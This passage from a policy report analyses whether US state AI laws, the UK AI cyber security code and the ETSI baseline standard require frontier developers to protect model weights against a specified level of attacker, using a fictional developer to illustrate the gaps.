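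The penalties also give Larkfield a reason to promise less. If its framework said it would stop state attackers, a successful theft by a state could itself be a violation, but the same theft is not a violation if the framework excludes states or names no attacker. A careful lawyer would tell Larkfield to describe what its security team does and to avoid saying whom the team can stop. Ordinary negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because the three laws leave other legal duties in place. Someone harmed by the stolen model could still sue, and could use the exclusion as evidence that Larkfield knew about the gap in its security.

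### What Illinois auditors would test

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described the change as a move from transparency to verification.

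The audit covers compliance with the law's section on frameworks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Auditors can see unredacted documents, so they would learn about an exclusion that Larkfield had hidden from the public. Larkfield could require them to read the documents on its premises and bar them from taking notes or making copies. These restrictions partly address the worry that spies would target the auditors.

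Suppose the framework requires two-person approval and limits each account to sending out 50 gigabytes a day. The auditor checks 200 of the year's access records, finds three with only one approver, and reports a deviation. The auditor also tests the limit and confirms that it works. The law does not require the auditor to point out that a thief could still copy Larkfield's two terabytes in 40 days, or to consider who made the network equipment. It requires auditors to have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, but does not mention experience with state hackers.

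These checks are still useful because an auditor could find that a developer lacks basic controls, as the Defense Department found among its contractors. But the audit is only as demanding as the developer's framework. If a developer promises 40 specific controls, the auditor can check each one, but if it promises only "industry-leading security", the auditor has almost nothing to check.

Some lawyers read the Illinois law as stronger than this. Nee wrote in September 2026, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, that the law requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. In practice, most developers will have to describe some safeguards and then maintain them. But the text sets no minimum, so a weak safeguard appears to be enough if the developer describes it accurately.

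### Reasons to leave the attacker open

Two reviews from late 2026 defended the states' general approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that governments may entrench bad policies if they act early and may expose the public to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, since they have most of the expertise, and gives the government evidence for better rules later.

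This reasoning applies fairly well to security. If a state legislature had written RAND's 2024 figures for attackers' staffing and budgets into law, it would now have to amend that law to account for AI agents. Published frameworks also let lawmakers see which attackers different companies consider realistic before choosing one that every company must be able to stop.

A state government is also badly placed to choose which attackers developers must stop. California's Office of Emergency Services does not collect foreign intelligence, and the federal agencies that do might not share it. A mistake by one state could affect the whole country, because a developer usually cannot protect a model's weights to one standard for California and another for Texas. If three states each named a different attacker, developers would in effect have to meet the strictest requirement.

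A state would not need secret intelligence to specify the kind of attacker a developer must stop. RAND's categories of attackers are public, and a law could refer to one of them or to a category chosen by a federal agency. Secret intelligence would help the state judge whether such an attacker is likely to target a particular developer, but it is less important for deciding that a model that could help kill thousands of people should be safe from a criminal gang.

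Supporters of the open approach also want developers to be free to choose their methods, which a law that named an attacker would still allow.

### What the laws give up

The main drawback is that the laws set no common minimum. Suppose Larkfield and a competitor have equally dangerous models. Larkfield plans for standard state operations, while the competitor plans only for amateurs, and both publish accurate frameworks and follow them. Both companies comply with all three laws, but a thief will target the competitor. Publication might shame the competitor into doing better, but only if somebody reads the framework and the competitor has not redacted the relevant passage.

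Verification is also harder, because how effective security is depends on the attacker. Singer and colleagues wanted governments to be able to verify companies' claims about how effective their practices are, but an inspector cannot judge whether Larkfield's defences are effective without first deciding whom they should stop.

Singer and colleagues thought that, after SB 53, California still had to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents and decide how much detail frameworks should contain. The state could improve incident reporting by requiring developers to report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt yet. It could also ask every developer to say in its framework which attackers it plans for, in terms that allow comparison, and to justify leaving out any stronger ones. Developers would still choose which attackers to plan for, as under the EU's code, but auditors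 would have a specific claim to test.

Anthropic's position has changed since 2024, when it argued that the state should not prescribe the contents of a safety plan. In November 2026, its chief executive proposed a federal law that might replace the state ones and would let the government block risky training. The proposal does not specify which attackers developers must stop, either.

New York may be able to act sooner than California or Illinois. Its new office can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act and can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so it could probably require developers to say in their frameworks which attackers their security is meant to stop. Using those powers to set a minimum attacker that every developer must be able to stop would be harder to justify, because the act only requires developers to describe their security and follow that description.

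## The UK code of practice and the ETSI baseline standard

The three American state laws apply only to very large developers, but the UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* covers almost everyone who builds or runs an AI system. DSIT, then the British government's science and technology department, published it in January 2025. The code requires each organisation to analyse its own threats, but it does not specify any attacker that all of them must be able to stop.

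### From a British code to a European standard

DSIT based the code on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with CISA and other foreign partners. It then took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same 13 principles as the British code and nearly the same wording.

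Most of the duties fall on three groups. Developers create or adapt AI models and systems, System Operators run them, and Data Custodians control the data that the models and systems use. One organisation can belong to all three groups. The principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal.

| Phase | What the principles cover | An example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | Train staff in AI security |
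| Development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | Keep an inventory of models, data and other assets |
| Deployment | Communication with users | Tell users where and how the system uses their data |
| Maintenance | Updates and monitoring | Provide security updates where possible |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | Securely delete data when retiring a system |

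The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation that wants to follow the code has to meet at least the requirements.

### Threat modelling without a minimum attacker

Under the third principle, developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". They should regularly review their threat modelling (working out how someone could attack a system and what to do about it) and include attacks specific to AI. The code gives three examples: data poisoning, model inversion (inferring private training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). All three involve the training data rather than theft of the model's weights.

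Organisations must also consider new risks whenever they change a setting, and developers must tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve. Operators choose their defences partly by cost and by how much risk the company will accept. The code adds that some risk will remain whatever they do.

An earlier draft of the code, in DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, went slightly further by requiring developers to list "adversarial motivations" and the routes an attacker with each motive might take. It would not have set a minimum attacker that developers had to stop either, but a developer with valuable weights would have struggled to justify leaving foreign intelligence services off the list.

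According to the *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), DSIT moved that requirement into separate guidance to keep the code from being too prescriptive. DSIT commissioned the guidance, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. He tells organisations to record the likelihood and severity of each threat, but his advice on threat modelling does not include listing motives.

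### "Proportionate" protection for weights

The code mentions model weights in only one requirement, which DSIT added after the consultation. It requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place" where training data or weights "could be confidential". Other requirements also help protect weights. Developers must have tools to track and secure their assets, and must keep separate development environments where people have only the access they need.

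Sotiropoulos is more specific, recommending encryption, multifactor login and alerts for unusual access to weights. He says a company that sells access to its own language model should keep the weights in isolated storage, in a dedicated enclave. These are good measures, but they are only examples, and an organisation can meet the code in other ways.

The code does not specify what protection should be proportionate to. In the earlier example, the security measure was too expensive for Larkfield, the fictional developer, relative to its own losses, but well worth buying if other people's losses were also counted. Larkfield could plausibly claim to follow the code without buying the measure.

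### One baseline for a toy shop and a frontier developer

Suppose a small toy shop called Pennick builds a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their orders. Pennick pays another company, Larkfield, for access to a model and never holds the weights. Pennick mainly worries that the chatbot will reveal customers' addresses or that someone will trick it into offering huge discounts. Larkfield holds two terabytes of weights that a foreign state wants.

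Both companies must train their staff, analyse threats, keep an inventory, control access, test their systems before release, publish a way for outsiders to report flaws, and have a plan for incidents. The last column of the table shows what else Larkfield would have to do if a law required it to stop most OC4 operations, RAND's category for standard operations by leading cyber powers.

| Requirement in the baseline | Pennick | Larkfield | What the OC4 duty would add for Larkfield |
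|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats | Considers leaks of customer data and tricks played on the chatbot | Considers theft, poisoning and tampering, but may decide that a state attack is unlikely and accept the risk | Plan for 100 skilled attackers with a year and $10 million, however unlikely Larkfield thinks they are |
| Protect assets | Protects order records and its login to Larkfield's service | Gives its weights "proportionate" protection | Enough protection to defeat most such operations, including those that use a planted employee |
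| Check suppliers | Assesses Larkfield's security | Assesses the outside software and models it uses | Plan for a state that has tampered with its network equipment |
| Test security | Tests the chatbot before launch, preferably with independent testers | Tests its model before release, also preferably with independent testers | Tests that imitate a state's methods |

The baseline does require different work from the two companies, because their assets and threats differ. But Larkfield decides how seriously to take the threat of a state attacker. If it can show that all 40 engineers with access to the weights need that access for their jobs, the UK code doesn't clearly require it to stop one of them from copying the weights for a bribe. Neither the UK code nor the ETSI standard mentions insiders, whereas the EU's code of practice requires companies to include them in their security goals.

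It would be absurd to require Pennick to stop an OC4 operation, because RAND's sample system for that level has about 100 security staff, probably more people than the shop employs. If the code named a single attacker for the whole economy, it would have to be one that Pennick could stop, such as an amateur with $1,000, and requiring Larkfield to stop the same attacker would add almost nothing. DSIT therefore had a good reason not to name a demanding attacker in a code for everyone. That reason does not apply to a second tier for the few companies whose weights would be dangerous if stolen, and such a tier could leave Pennick's duties unchanged.

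Pennick can also put some pressure on Larkfield. The code requires organisations to investigate the outside providers they work with, and recommends making sure that those providers follow the code too. If thousands of customers ask, Larkfield has a commercial reason to comply. But Larkfield can truthfully say it follows the code even if it has no defence against states. With a second tier, customers could ask which attackers Larkfield can stop.

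### What the consultation found

DSIT invited comments from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Many came from trade bodies that spoke for several members. Of the 72 organisations that gave a location, 54% were in the UK and 26% in North America.

Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. On the amount of detail, 32% considered it insufficient and only 45% considered it sufficient. DSIT called this 45% a majority, but commissioned the implementation guide in response to the criticism. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, though very few gave figures.

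Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. Opponents of the plan often raised this point, but there were only about 13 of them, and not all explained their opposition. DSIT replied that it would focus on the global standard because most respondents supported its approach.

When DSIT asked what its risk assessment had missed, respondents raised risks specific to frontier AI, but the published summary reports no calls for stricter security duties for frontier developers. DSIT never asked whether the companies with the most dangerous models should have to stop stronger attackers, so the 80% support for a common baseline is poor evidence of whether respondents would support an extra duty for those companies.

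### Reach, testing and uptake

The baseline covers far more organisations and models than the American state laws do. It has no threshold for revenue or training compute, so it includes the many Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It also covers systems that a company builds only for its own use, such as an internal model that speeds up research. The main exception is for academics who create AI systems purely for research and will not deploy them.

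Conformance to the standard is also fairly easy to test. The 13 principles expand into 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, and ETSI has a companion specification on how to check conformance. An assessor can quickly confirm that Larkfield has an inventory or a recovery plan, but can't judge whether its protection for the weights is proportionate without some idea of who might try to steal them.

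International uptake has been quick. National standards bodies approved the European standard by vote, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its version a week later. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traced the standard to the British code and the 2023 guidelines, which agencies from 18 countries had endorsed.

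When a standards body adopts the text, it becomes an official national standard, but companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. The Estonian catalogue does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation. A developer that met it would therefore probably have to show separately that its security was "adequate" under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

### Whether Britain has gone further for frontier developers

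In the foreword to DSIT's January 2025 response, the minister promised separate, binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The promise was about AI safety in general and did not specify any security duty.

Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October 2026 the government still had not agreed how far its rules should go or which risks they should address. That month it proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspectors could then find out how many people at Larkfield can copy the weights, but they would still need a standard to judge that number against.

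In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards in its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that the government lacked legal powers to access models, that nobody independently verified companies' safety claims, and that companies did not have to report incidents. Theft of weights was not one of the ten, although independent verification and incident reports would both help a regulator deal with it.

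The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models in a BBC interview on 6 December. He argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so a law passed by Britain alone could restrict its access to foreign technology (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He was speaking after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

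Reynolds was talking about testing, but his argument applies to security too. If Britain alone required Larkfield to stop OC4 operations, Larkfield could withdraw its model from the British market and leave the weights as poorly protected as before. British hospitals and companies would lose the model, and a thief could still use a stolen copy to attack them.

Developers would find it harder to avoid a requirement that several countries imposed together. ETSI could add a second tier to its standard specifying an attacker that developers of the most dangerous models must be able to stop, and countries that had adopted the baseline could then jointly make that tier compulsory. No such tier appears to be planned, and no British law or guidance from 2026 appears to set a minimum level of attacker that frontier developers must be able to stop.
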